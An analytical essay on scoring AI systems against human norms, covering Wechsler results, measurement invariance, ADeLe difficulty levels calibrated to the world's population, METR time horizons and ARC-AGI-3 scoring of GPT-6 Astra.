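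Most of these models outperformed nearly everyone with words and numbers but did worse than nearly everyone with pictures. All of them are now far out of date, so the table is not a guide to current AI. It does show that even one faculty may be too broad for a single score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's perceptual reasoning score, at the 10th percentile, combines scores at the 50th percentile for balancing shapes on a scale, the 25th for completing patterns and the 0.4th for assembling visual puzzles.

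The working memory scores are the least convincing. In one of these tests, a psychologist reads out a series of digits and the person repeats them from memory. A language model receives the digits as text, which it can still read while it answers. People who could look at the list would repeat it almost perfectly too. The researchers acknowledge that some of the converted tests gave the models this kind of advantage. Other differences put the models at a disadvantage. The prompts still contained instructions such as "Listen", and some models replied that they couldn't hear or that they were listening, without attempting the task. The norms describe people who took the original test, so we can't correct exactly for either kind of change.

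Galatzer-Levy and colleagues (2026) report Wechsler scores for six of the same models, all from 2024 or earlier. Instead of giving newer models the Wechsler tests, they wrote a harder set of similar tests and normed it on AI models rather than people. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 80% of the pattern puzzles right, compared with 29% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The score for spotting what is missing from a picture rose from 53% to 80%. The old weakness with images had clearly shrunk, but these figures don't show how many people the newer model would outscore.

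### Does a percentile mean the same for a machine?

That a system answered more questions correctly than 90% of people is simply a fact about the test. To conclude that it reasons better than 90% of people, an evaluator has to assume that the questions measure the same ability in both. Test specialists call this measurement invariance. They usually check it between groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. A question meets the requirement if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whichever group they belong to:

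P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

For tasks with a range of scores, the usual model is:

task score = *a* + *b* × ability + noise

Specialists fit this model to both groups and check three things. The same tasks should group together as measures of one ability in both groups. The groups should also have the same *b*, which measures how strongly ability affects the score, and the same *a*, which is the score at an ability of zero on the chosen scale. If *a* is lower for one group, something other than the ability makes the task harder for its members.

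Suppose a reasoning test has equal numbers of verbal and visual questions. People average 55% on both kinds, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the whole test. A system gets 95% of the verbal questions right and 15% of the visual ones, so it also scores 55%, which puts it at the 50th percentile. Now the evaluator changes the test to 70% verbal questions. If the human distribution stays the same, the system scores 71% and moves up to about the 95th percentile, although neither its ability nor anyone else's has changed. The mix of questions hardly affects the scores of people who are about equally good at both kinds, but it determines where this system ranks among them.

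The Wechsler results include cases like this. Every model given the visual tests scored at least 64 points lower on perceptual reasoning than on verbal comprehension, on a scale where the standard deviation is 15. According to Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, only about 0.2% of the people in the norming sample had a comparable gap. Gemini Nano was at the 99.6th percentile for repeating digits in order but at the 2nd for repeating them backwards, a difference found in fewer than one person in 1,000. Psychologists can reasonably treat the two tasks as signs of one ability in people, but not in Gemini Nano.

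*CogGym* covers more recent models, released up to April 2026. Wu and colleagues generated the human test and the AI prompt from the same specification, so the instructions, material and answer options matched closely. They measured agreement with R², the squared correlation between average human answers and average model answers. A value of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. In experiments that used text, R² was 0.93 between two halves of the human participants and 0.59 between the best model and humans. In experiments that used video, the figures were 0.92 and 0.43.

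People and models therefore respond differently to changes in a question, even when the wording is the same for both. This makes it risky to assume that a question works the same way for both. It doesn't prove that percentiles are wrong, because many of the experiments ask for judgements with no correct answer, such as how much someone is to blame, and a model could also differ from people by making fewer mistakes.

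None of these papers includes a formal test of measurement invariance between people and AI systems. Estimating *a* and *b* for machines would require results from a large group of them, and it isn't clear which systems that group should include. Wu and colleagues tested 50 models, which is enough to calculate statistics, but many of them belong to the same few families, so they are not 50 independent examples of AI systems.

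### Burden's objection

Burden argues that AI systems form no stable population. Training a leading model is so expensive that only a few exist at any time, and new ones soon replace them. Nobody knows how similar two models would be if a company trained the same design twice on the same data. Burden concludes that evaluators shouldn't rely on norm-referenced scores unless a stable population emerges, and should move towards fixed standards.

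A strong objection to ranking AI systems against one another is that a model at the 90th percentile this year might be at the 20th next year without having changed. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, for example, normed tests on AI models, using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the reference. They say that evaluators will have to update the questions and norms periodically because newer models are already approaching the maximum score on several tests.

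The objection doesn't apply directly to DeepMind's protocol, because its percentiles come from human scores. There are billions of people, and their abilities change slowly, so an evaluator can sample them again next year and expect much the same distribution. The objection doesn't apply to item response theory either if the evaluator estimates the difficulty of the questions from human answers. If she uses AI answers, the estimates may change with every new generation of models.

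But without a stable population of machines, it is hard to check whether human norms are valid for them, since the usual tests of invariance need a group of machines. An evaluator can partly get around this by examining one system at a time. With data from enough people, she can find those with the same total score as the system and check whether any of them has a similar pattern of right and wrong answers. The Wechsler test's figures on how common a given gap between a person's scores is work in much the same way. If almost nobody has the system's pattern, she should report the result for each task separately, because the percentile for the whole faculty is likely to mislead.

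Another of Burden's arguments does apply to human norms. Computer programs have outperformed most people on Raven's pattern puzzles since the 1990s, yet nobody would say that those programs reasoned better than most people. People who do well on the puzzles also tend to do well on other new problems, but a program could solve every puzzle and be useless at everything else. The test is a good measure of reasoning in people because of how human minds work, so it may not be a good measure in machines.

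Using many varied tasks, as Burnell and colleagues propose, makes such a narrow program easier to detect. It can't establish that the tasks predict the same things for machines as for people, and Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show how the ten faculties relate to performance on real work. One test would be to give the same long project to people and AI systems at the same percentile in planning. If the systems did consistently worse, a given planning percentile would predict weaker performance on such projects for a machine than for a person.

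## Tying difficulty levels to the world's population

Burnell and colleagues' method requires people to take every test that the AI system takes, and recruiting them again for each new benchmark is slow and expensive. To avoid this, Romero and colleagues rate what each question demands on fixed scales and define the levels of those scales by the share of all living people who would answer correctly. An evaluator could then compare a system with humanity on a new benchmark without testing any people. The proposal is a hybrid because its ratings describe what a question requires, as a fixed standard does, while its levels refer to a group of people, as a percentile does.

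### Rating what a question demands

The scales come from the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") project. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each question on 18 of them. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is ("atypicality") and how long a competent person would need for it ("volume"), which make it harder without requiring more ability. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand), and a rubric describes every level and gives three sample questions.

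The same question can have very different difficulty levels on different scales. In a well-known puzzle, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its work, five of the researchers rated a sample themselves and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and theirs averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. People and the model evidently apply the rubrics in much the same way, but this doesn't prove that people find a question rated 4 harder than one rated 3.

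An AI system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that don't demand more on any other scale. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues put Llama 3.1 405B at 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, and it answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but the ability estimate would still be 4.3.

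### From a share of people to a level

Zhou and colleagues wanted a level 3 on one scale to be comparable with a level 3 on another. For knowledge, they thought of the five levels as elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, they estimated that roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) could answer a question at level *l*. They applied the same tenfold ratio to all the scales as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to later work.

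Romero and colleagues, six of whom also worked on the ADeLe paper, attempt that calibration. Their formula is:

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

Here *L* is the level, *p* is the share of all living people who would answer correctly, and *B* is the base, the factor by which that share shrinks from one level to the next. A question that everyone can answer is at level 0. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The scale has no upper limit, although the formula gives no finite level to a question that no living person could answer.

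Suppose that 2% of humanity could answer a question. Its level depends on the base:

- with base 10, −log₁₀(0.02) = 1.7
- with base 5.1, −ln(0.02) / ln(5.1) = 3.91 / 1.63 = 2.4

A smaller base divides the same range of difficulty into more steps, so the same question, measured against the same people, can have a different level. A level therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the base.

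Romero and colleagues give the original ADeLe rule as *L* = log_*B*(√*B* / *p*), which adds half a level and puts the same question at 2.2 with base 10. The "one person in 10^(*l* − 1)" rule adds a whole level and puts it at 2.7.

Zhou and colleagues also give a stricter rule, under which a question passes level *l* if at least 95% of samples of 10^*l* people include someone who answers correctly. They assign a question the highest level that passes, but they must mean the lowest, because larger samples are always more likely to include such a person. If 2% of people answer a question correctly, 87% of samples of 100 people would include one of them, and practically all samples of 1,000 would, so the question is at level 3. Anyone comparing levels from different papers should check which rule each one used.

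### Asking language models about humanity

To estimate the world's success rates, Romero and colleagues gathered results from five existing sources, using only questions that need no pictures:

| Source | People tested | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA | 15-year-old pupils in 57 countries | 64 in reading, mathematics and science |
| TIMSS | Pupils aged about 9–10 and 13–14 in dozens of countries | 300 in mathematics and science |
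| ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests | Mostly students; in the original sample, about 75% lived in the United States | 25 |
| UK Biobank | 168,415 British adults in middle and older age | 13, with a two-minute limit |
| ReliabilityBench | 189 residents of the US and UK | 401 |

None of these groups is representative of the world's population, so the researchers asked language models to adjust the results. They gave each model a description of the test-takers, the question and the group's success rate on it, and asked what the rate would be for the whole world.

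In one PISA question, only 19% of pupils could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace and a formula for his steps per minute. The model is prompted to estimate how likely a randomly chosen person would be to succeed under similar exam conditions, considering age, health, access to education, forgetting and cognitive decline. With base 10, an estimate of 8% would put the question at level 1.1, and 4% would put it at 1.4.

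Romero and colleagues put such questions to five models from 2025: GPT-5 Chat, GPT-4.1, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Grok 3. They also wrote 27 versions of each prompt, in case the wording affected the answers.

### Does the adjustment work?

Nobody knows the true success rate for the world, so the researchers tested the models on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave a model the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the rate for everyone who took that test. They also calculated how well the subgroup's unadjusted rate predicted the overall rate.

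| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the models | 0.03–0.04 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Average error of the unadjusted rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation of the models' predictions with the true rates | 0.92–0.98 | 0.53–0.71 |
| Correlation of the unadjusted rates with the true rates | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 means three percentage points. On PISA, the models' errors were between 0.09 and 0.11 and their correlations between 0.76 and 0.83.

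On ICAR, the adjustment cut the average error by about half, but the correlations were already too high to improve much. On TIMSS, two of the five models had a smaller average error than the unadjusted rates, by less than one percentage point, and the other three had a larger one. All five had lower correlations than the unadjusted rates.

The correlations fell, so the models must have adjusted some questions more than others, and often the wrong ones. Adding or subtracting the same amount for every question doesn't change a correlation. If one country's pupils did ten points better than average on everything, a model could subtract ten points from each of their rates, which would remove the error and leave the correlation unchanged. A difficulty scale has to put questions in the right order, and an evaluator who wanted that order for the TIMSS questions would have done better to use the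 unadjusted rates.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, since 0.83 is an average across countries, while the models' figures pool the predictions for all countries, which can lower a correlation. But pooling doesn't explain the gap, because when Romero and colleagues looked at countries separately and sorted them into two clusters, the models' correlation was only about 0.59 in the better cluster and close to zero in the other, a sign of cultural bias.

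### From part of a sample to the whole world

Even the good results on ICAR come from an easy test, because each subgroup is part of the group whose rate the model has to predict:

whole group's rate = *w* × subgroup's rate + (1 − *w*) × everyone else's rate

Here *w* is the subgroup's share of the whole group. Women made up 66% of the original ICAR sample. If 50% of the women and 60% of the men answered a question correctly, the rate for the whole sample would be 53.4%. Someone who knew nothing about the men and used the women's rate as an estimate for the whole sample would be off by only 3.4 points.

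The pupils in PISA represent about 20 million 15-year-olds, roughly 0.25% of the people alive, so an estimate for the whole world depends almost entirely on the other 99.75%. The validation shows that models can sometimes adjust for differences among test-takers. Estimating how humanity would do is much harder, because it requires predicting results for people as different from the test-takers as infants, or adults who never went to school, and the validation doesn't test that.

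The models' world estimates also differ from one another. Romero and colleagues report an average "error" for each model's world estimates, but nobody knows the true world rates, so these figures can only measure the distance from the rates of the people who took the test. On PISA, that distance was 13 percentage points for DeepSeek v3.1 and 33 for GPT-4.1, so the two models' estimates must differ by at least 20 points on average. On TIMSS, the same comparison gives a difference of at least 35 points.

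The paper treats a short distance as a sign of accuracy and says that DeepSeek performed best on UK Biobank. By that measure, a model could get a perfect score by giving the British result as the world's.

Average errors in percentage points are also a poor measure of accuracy at the upper levels, which matter most for strong AI systems. Suppose that one person in a thousand can answer a question, which puts it at level 3 with base 10. An estimate three percentage points too high would be 3.1%, which would put the question at level 1.5. The same error on a question that half of humanity can answer would hardly change its level.

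### How much harder is each level?

Romero and colleagues then checked whether the tenfold rule holds. For each scale, they selected the questions that demanded at least as much on that scale as on any other. They converted the estimated world success rates into base-10 levels, averaged these at each level of the rubric, and fitted a straight line through the averages. If the line has slope *m*, the base is 10^*m*, so a slope of 1 would confirm the tenfold rule.

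| Scale | Fitted base | People who succeed one level up, for every 1,000 who succeed at a given level |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 31 |
| Attention | 17 | 58 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 149 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 197 |
| Learning and abstraction | 3.2 | 315 |
| Atypicality | 3.0 | 334 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 575 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 625 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 794 |

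Moving up four steps, from level 1 to level 5, should make success 10,000 times rarer. With the fitted base for volume, success becomes about a million times rarer, but with the fitted base for comprehension, it becomes only 6.6 times rarer (1.6⁴). If 60% of people could answer a comprehension question at level 1, about 9% could still answer one at level 5, which the rubric describes as very high.

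Romero and colleagues describe the base for comprehension as roughly 1. With a base of exactly 1, the same share of people would succeed at every level, so the levels would not measure human difficulty. The formula would also fail, because it divides by ln(1), which is zero. A base slightly above 1 avoids the division by zero, but it would put a comprehension question that 2% of people could answer at level 8.3, far above the top of the rubric.

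There are at least two possible explanations. The rubric may describe something other than what makes a text hard for people, or the data may contain too few hard questions to reveal the difference. Romero and colleagues want to move some existing questions to lower levels and find harder ones for levels 4 and 5, which would help in either case. On the scale for understanding other minds, people's estimated performance was better on questions with higher ratings, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of examples at levels 3 and 4.

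They consider the knowledge and metacognition scales well calibrated and see no reason to change them. That is generous, because with a base of 5.1, success at level 5 is about 680 times rarer than at level 1, far short of the 10,000 times that a base of 10 would give.

The position of the fitted line for knowledge is also hard to believe. The line has a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of 0.80, so a question at level 3, roughly high-school knowledge, has an estimated difficulty of 0.80 + 3 × 0.71 = 2.93. Under the paper's formula at this stage, which includes the extra half level, only about one person in 270 could answer such a question, and that seems far too few for high-school material.

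All these bases are rough estimates. Each line is fitted to at most five averages, and an average of a few questions counts as much as an average of hundreds. For atypicality, the line explains only 12% of the variation in the averages. The paper also sometimes explains the bases by what is difficult for a language model, although the estimates are supposed to be about people.

If evaluators use a separate base for each scale, the same level will represent different shares of the world's population. Level 3 would mean about one person in 130 for knowledge but about one in 33,000 for volume. To compare a system's results across scales, evaluators would have to convert every level into a share of people or into levels with a common base.

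### Is the scale circular?

Measuring people on the scale might seem circular, since human results define its levels. Romero and colleagues reply with their analogy of the average foot as a unit, which could also measure individual feet. This answers the objection well, because choosing the unit settles what the average is, but we would still have to find out whose feet are longer. They suggest that pupils who took PISA might similarly turn out to be above the world average in metacognition and below it in everyday knowledge.

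However, the analogy only works if somebody has measured the feet. Here, language models estimated the average from a few unusual groups. A language model also rated the questions, and the finished scale is meant to measure language models. If the models share an error about what people find hard, it will distort the scale and then their own scores.

Suppose 20% of humanity could answer a question but the models estimated 2%. With base 10, the question would be at level 1.7 instead of 0.7, and a system that answered it would get credit for an ability ten times as rare as it really is. Researchers could catch such mistakes by giving some of the questions to adults from groups that the five sources leave out. They wouldn't need a perfect sample of humanity to detect a tenfold error.

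### A level is not a percentile

Even with perfect estimates, a system's level wouldn't show how many people it outperforms. For example, suppose a system answers half of 100 questions at level 2 with base 10, meaning that 1% of humanity can answer each one. If the same 1% of people can answer all 100 questions and everyone else can answer none, the system is at the 99th percentile. But if each question asks for a word in a different rare language, hardly anyone could answer more than a few, and the system would outscore everyone alive. The system has the same ability level in both cases, but its percentile also depends on whether the people who succeed on one question succeed on the others, which can't be determined from the success rate for each question.

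In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team shares Burden's objection to scores that depend on which other AI systems were tested. It also argues that neither the AGI Score nor DeepMind's framework can explain and predict performance well, because they lack general scales. The ADeLe ratings have predictive value even without the new calibration. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings which questions an AI system would get right. Given one question the system had answered correctly and one it had got wrong, both from benchmarks left out of the training, the model rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

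An evaluator who wants to predict whether a system will succeed at a new task can use the original ratings without calibrating them to the world's population. She needs the calibration only to estimate how many people could do the same task, and testing a sample of people would be a better way to find that out.

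## Scoring performance beyond the human range

Testing people doesn't show how hard a question is if none of them can answer it. This used to be a minor problem in scoring AI against people, but it now affects whole subjects because the best systems outperform everyone who takes the same test. Most scoring methods then either cap the score or extrapolate beyond the human data.

### The same score for a student and a historic proof

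GPT-5 scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, but the pass marks required nothing beyond undergraduate work. Since then, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. According to AGI Society, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an unreleased model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, to convert the proof into a form that a computer can check and to verify it.

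Astra answers 97.6% of the questions in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that Astra had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

None of this can raise an AGI Score. A very good mathematics student, GPT-5 and OpenAI's unreleased model would all get 10 out of 10. An evaluator who looked only at these scores would conclude that AI made no progress in mathematics between 2025 and 2026.

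Harder questions only delay the point at which models approach the maximum score. Almost no one could answer the questions in FrontierMath Tier 4 when it came out in 2025, but a year later Astra was 2.4 points short of the maximum.

### When nobody in the sample does better

Percentiles have a limit too. If a system outscores all *n* people in a random sample, some people outside the sample may still be better than the system. Let *q* be their share of the population. The chance that a sample includes none of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The largest *q* that would still leave a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

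(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After beating 1,000 people, the system could still be worse than 0.3% of the population. In a country with 200 million adults, that is 600,000 people. To show that no more than one person in a million could beat the system, an evaluator would have to test about three million people.

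A percentile doesn't show how far an AI system outscores the best person, even with a huge sample, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the best person in the sample answers 47 of 50 questions correctly, an AI system that answers 48 and another that answers all 50 both outscore 100% of the sample. Their percentiles would be the same even if the second system could also solve hundreds of harder questions that the first could not.

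Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by setting their most demanding profile at the 99th percentile, because a sample's maximum depends on one person and its uncertainty is hard to quantify. In a random sample of 1,000, there is a 95% chance that the best person's level is between the top one in 270 and the top one in 40,000 of the whole population, which differ by a factor of about 150. For the tenth-best person, who marks the 99th percentile, the ends of the equivalent range differ by a factor of less than four.

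A common way to estimate uncertainty is to draw many new samples from the people already in the data, allowing repeats, and see how much the result varies. This works badly for a maximum, because about 63% of the new samples will include the same best person and none can include a better one. The maximum also tends to rise with sample size, so a company that tested 10,000 people would tend to set itself a higher standard than one that tested 1,000. Burnell and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about this, because the caption to their drawing of the third profile describes a system that beats the sample maximum.

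An evaluator might try to score a system that outperforms everyone tested by fitting a normal curve to the human scores and estimating how rare the system's score would be. Suppose people solve an average of 60 puzzles in an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, and the best of 1,000 people solves 92. A system that solves 110 is five standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, only one person in 3.5 million would do that well.

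But the sample contains no evidence about scores that high. If 99% of people followed this curve and the other 1% had the same average but twice the spread, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten of these unusual people, too few to reveal the difference. Yet one person in 16,000 would solve at least 110 puzzles, over 200 times as many as the simple curve implies. The further the system scores above the sample, the more its estimated rarity depends on the choice of curve. On an intelligence scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of at least 200 would correspond to one person in 76 billion, which is more than nine times the number of people alive.

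### For and against a cap

Caps prevent extra points for a strength from hiding a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power. If graders had awarded another 43 points for research mathematics, a system with GPT-5's scores would have reached 100% despite storing nothing in long-term memory.

A cap is also appropriate if the only question is whether a system has reached human level. Someone who wants to know whether AI can read as well as a graduate doesn't need to know how far it exceeds that level.

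The cap only partly prevents strengths from offsetting weaknesses, though. Below full marks, a 2-point gain in mathematics still makes up for a 2-point loss in memory. If the engine comparison were literally true, evaluators should report the lowest of the ten scores instead of their sum. GPT-5 would then have scored zero. Publishing the whole profile, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, is a better solution, but each score in it still stops at 10.

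The main argument against a cap is that people may need to know about abilities beyond the human range. A system could be unable to remember yesterday's work and still be better than any human at breaking into computer networks. Its AGI Score would be below 100%, and its ability beyond the cap would add nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues deal with this by separately defining some dangerous kinds of AI, including "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI", which they think could arrive before or after AGI.

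"A Definition of AGI" separately defines superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The AGI Score can't measure this, because a system that only just reached every pass mark would score 100%, and so would one that could do a century of science in a week. The Superhuman level at the top of Morris and colleagues' scale has the same limitation, since it requires a system to be better than every human but doesn't distinguish a slight advantage from an overwhelming one.

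### Scales that continue upward

Chess players solved a version of this problem long ago. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another and has no top score. If player A has rating *A* and player B has rating *B*, then, with a draw counting as half a win:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400))

In chess ratings, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The best chess programs are rated above 3600, which would give them an expected score of about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. That figure is rough, because the programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. But the ratings can still measure whether a new program is stronger than the last one, decades after people stopped beating the best programs.

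Elo requires opponents, so it can't directly score performance on mathematical problems. Item response theory solves this by treating each question as an opponent whose rating is its difficulty. The formula is the same except for the units, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points. If the best person in a sample has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, a system three logits above her has a 95% chance.

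To measure a system that outperforms everyone in the human sample, evaluators need questions that nobody in the sample can answer. They can estimate the difficulty of easier questions from human answers, then use AI systems that attempt both sets to place the harder ones on the same scale. Above the best person's score, the scale depends only on AI answers, so it may not match what people would find difficult. A system that answers every question correctly has no finite score until evaluators add harder ones.

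A high position on such a scale doesn't guarantee human-level performance on other tasks. The research group Epoch AI uses a related method to combine many benchmarks into its capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

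#### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays experienced software, machine-learning and security specialists to do tasks of different lengths, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
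3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, rather than having an even chance on each.

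The measure has no fixed maximum, but METR soon ran short of long tasks. In January 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, with measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). None took longer than 30 hours. In March, METR estimated that the choice of tasks alone often made its results uncertain by a factor of two in either direction (METR, 2026). When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

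*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next major update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that were more open-ended. Progress remained exponential on some kinds of work, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

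The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

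The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the difference between individual people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the measure is much better for tracking growth than for stating the length of task a system can do.

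Performance in ordinary work can be far lower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The two kinds of task differ greatly, so the gap doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that a model with a horizon of many hours can do an employee's work for that long.

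METR's scale also depends on human completion times, even at its upper end. A task that takes an expert a month is harder than one that takes her an hour, but she can do both. Nobody had solved Navier–Stokes, so it had no human completion time, and a system's ability to solve it has no obvious place on the scale.

#### Beyond one person in eight billion

The levels proposed by Romero and colleagues, which are based on the share of living people who could answer a question, end at about the same point. With base 10, a question that only one person in eight billion could answer is at level 9.9, the highest level that human answers can define. Unlike Elo, this scale cannot measure performance on questions that no living person can answer. An evaluator could define level 11 as one person in 100 billion, which is close to the number of people who have ever lived, but she could not check whether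 a question belonged there.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares moves

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats intelligence as efficiency in learning, measured by the number of moves a player needs the first time they play one of its puzzle games. Random trial and error adds to the count because only moves are counted, not the thinking between them. As of March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%.

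The scoring rules, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also sets out, are as follows:

1. Around ten members of the public play each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who finish it by number of moves and takes the middle player's result as the human baseline. With an even number of finishers, it takes the slower of the two in the middle.
2. It divides the baseline by the number of moves the AI made and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.
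3. The AI can earn at most 115% on a level.
4. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.
5. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that completes four levels out of five gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%.
6. The final score is the average across all games, with a maximum of 100%.

For one level, this gives:

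level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (baseline moves / AI's moves)²

The formula in the foundation's paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%.

The cap on each level stops a lucky shortcut from dominating the result. If people need 20 moves and an AI finds a trick that takes two, the squared ratio is 100, so without a cap the AI would score 10,000% on that level. The cap used to be 100%, but ARC Prize raised it because, as *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, people who easily beat the baseline on most levels could not make up the marks they lost on one poor level. ARC Prize also replaced the original baseline, the second-best player, because one unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match.

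The higher cap allows some compensation. Suppose that an AI earns 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game. It then needs only 70% on the last level to get 100% for the game:

(10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70) / 15 = 1

An AI system could use 19% more moves than the baseline on the hardest level and still score 100%. ARC Prize describes that score as matching or beating the median player's efficiency on every level, which is slightly more than the rules require.

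The baseline is also higher than "median human" suggests, because it leaves out people who didn't finish. In one public game, 14 people played and only two completed the last level. The slower of those two sets the baseline, so an AI has to match the second-best of 14 players. In another game, all ten players finished, and the baseline for the last level is close to an ordinary result. ARC Prize tested 458 people, but in a typical game each level's baseline uses results from at most about ten of them.

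#### What Astra's two scores measured

GPT-6 Astra played the same private games with two kinds of connecting software, or harnesses. In the Standard harness, it has to write down whatever it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
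|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, therefore come from different reasoning settings as well as different software. The software matters far more, since Astra did much better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The lower score partly measures how well Astra chooses and writes its notes, while the higher one measures how efficiently it learns the games when OpenAI's own software manages its memory.

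TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier model had used the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold improvement.

Astra's score of 99.9% doesn't show how far it is ahead of people, because most of its advantage earned no credit. In the adapter at maximum effort, it used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline. Credit stops increasing at about 7% fewer moves, where 1/0.93² reaches the maximum of about 1.15.

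Whether Astra is beyond the human range also depends on whether the evaluator measures moves or cost. Astra needed fewer moves than people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. That is about 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The test had been almost impossible for AI eight months earlier, but these scores left almost no room for improvement. ARC Prize could separate the leaders a little longer by publishing the ratio of human to AI moves without a cap, perhaps as a median so that a few shortcuts couldn't distort it. But every level has a shortest solution, which limits the ratio however intelligent the player is. If people need 20 moves and the shortest solution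 takes eight, the ratio can't go above 2.5.

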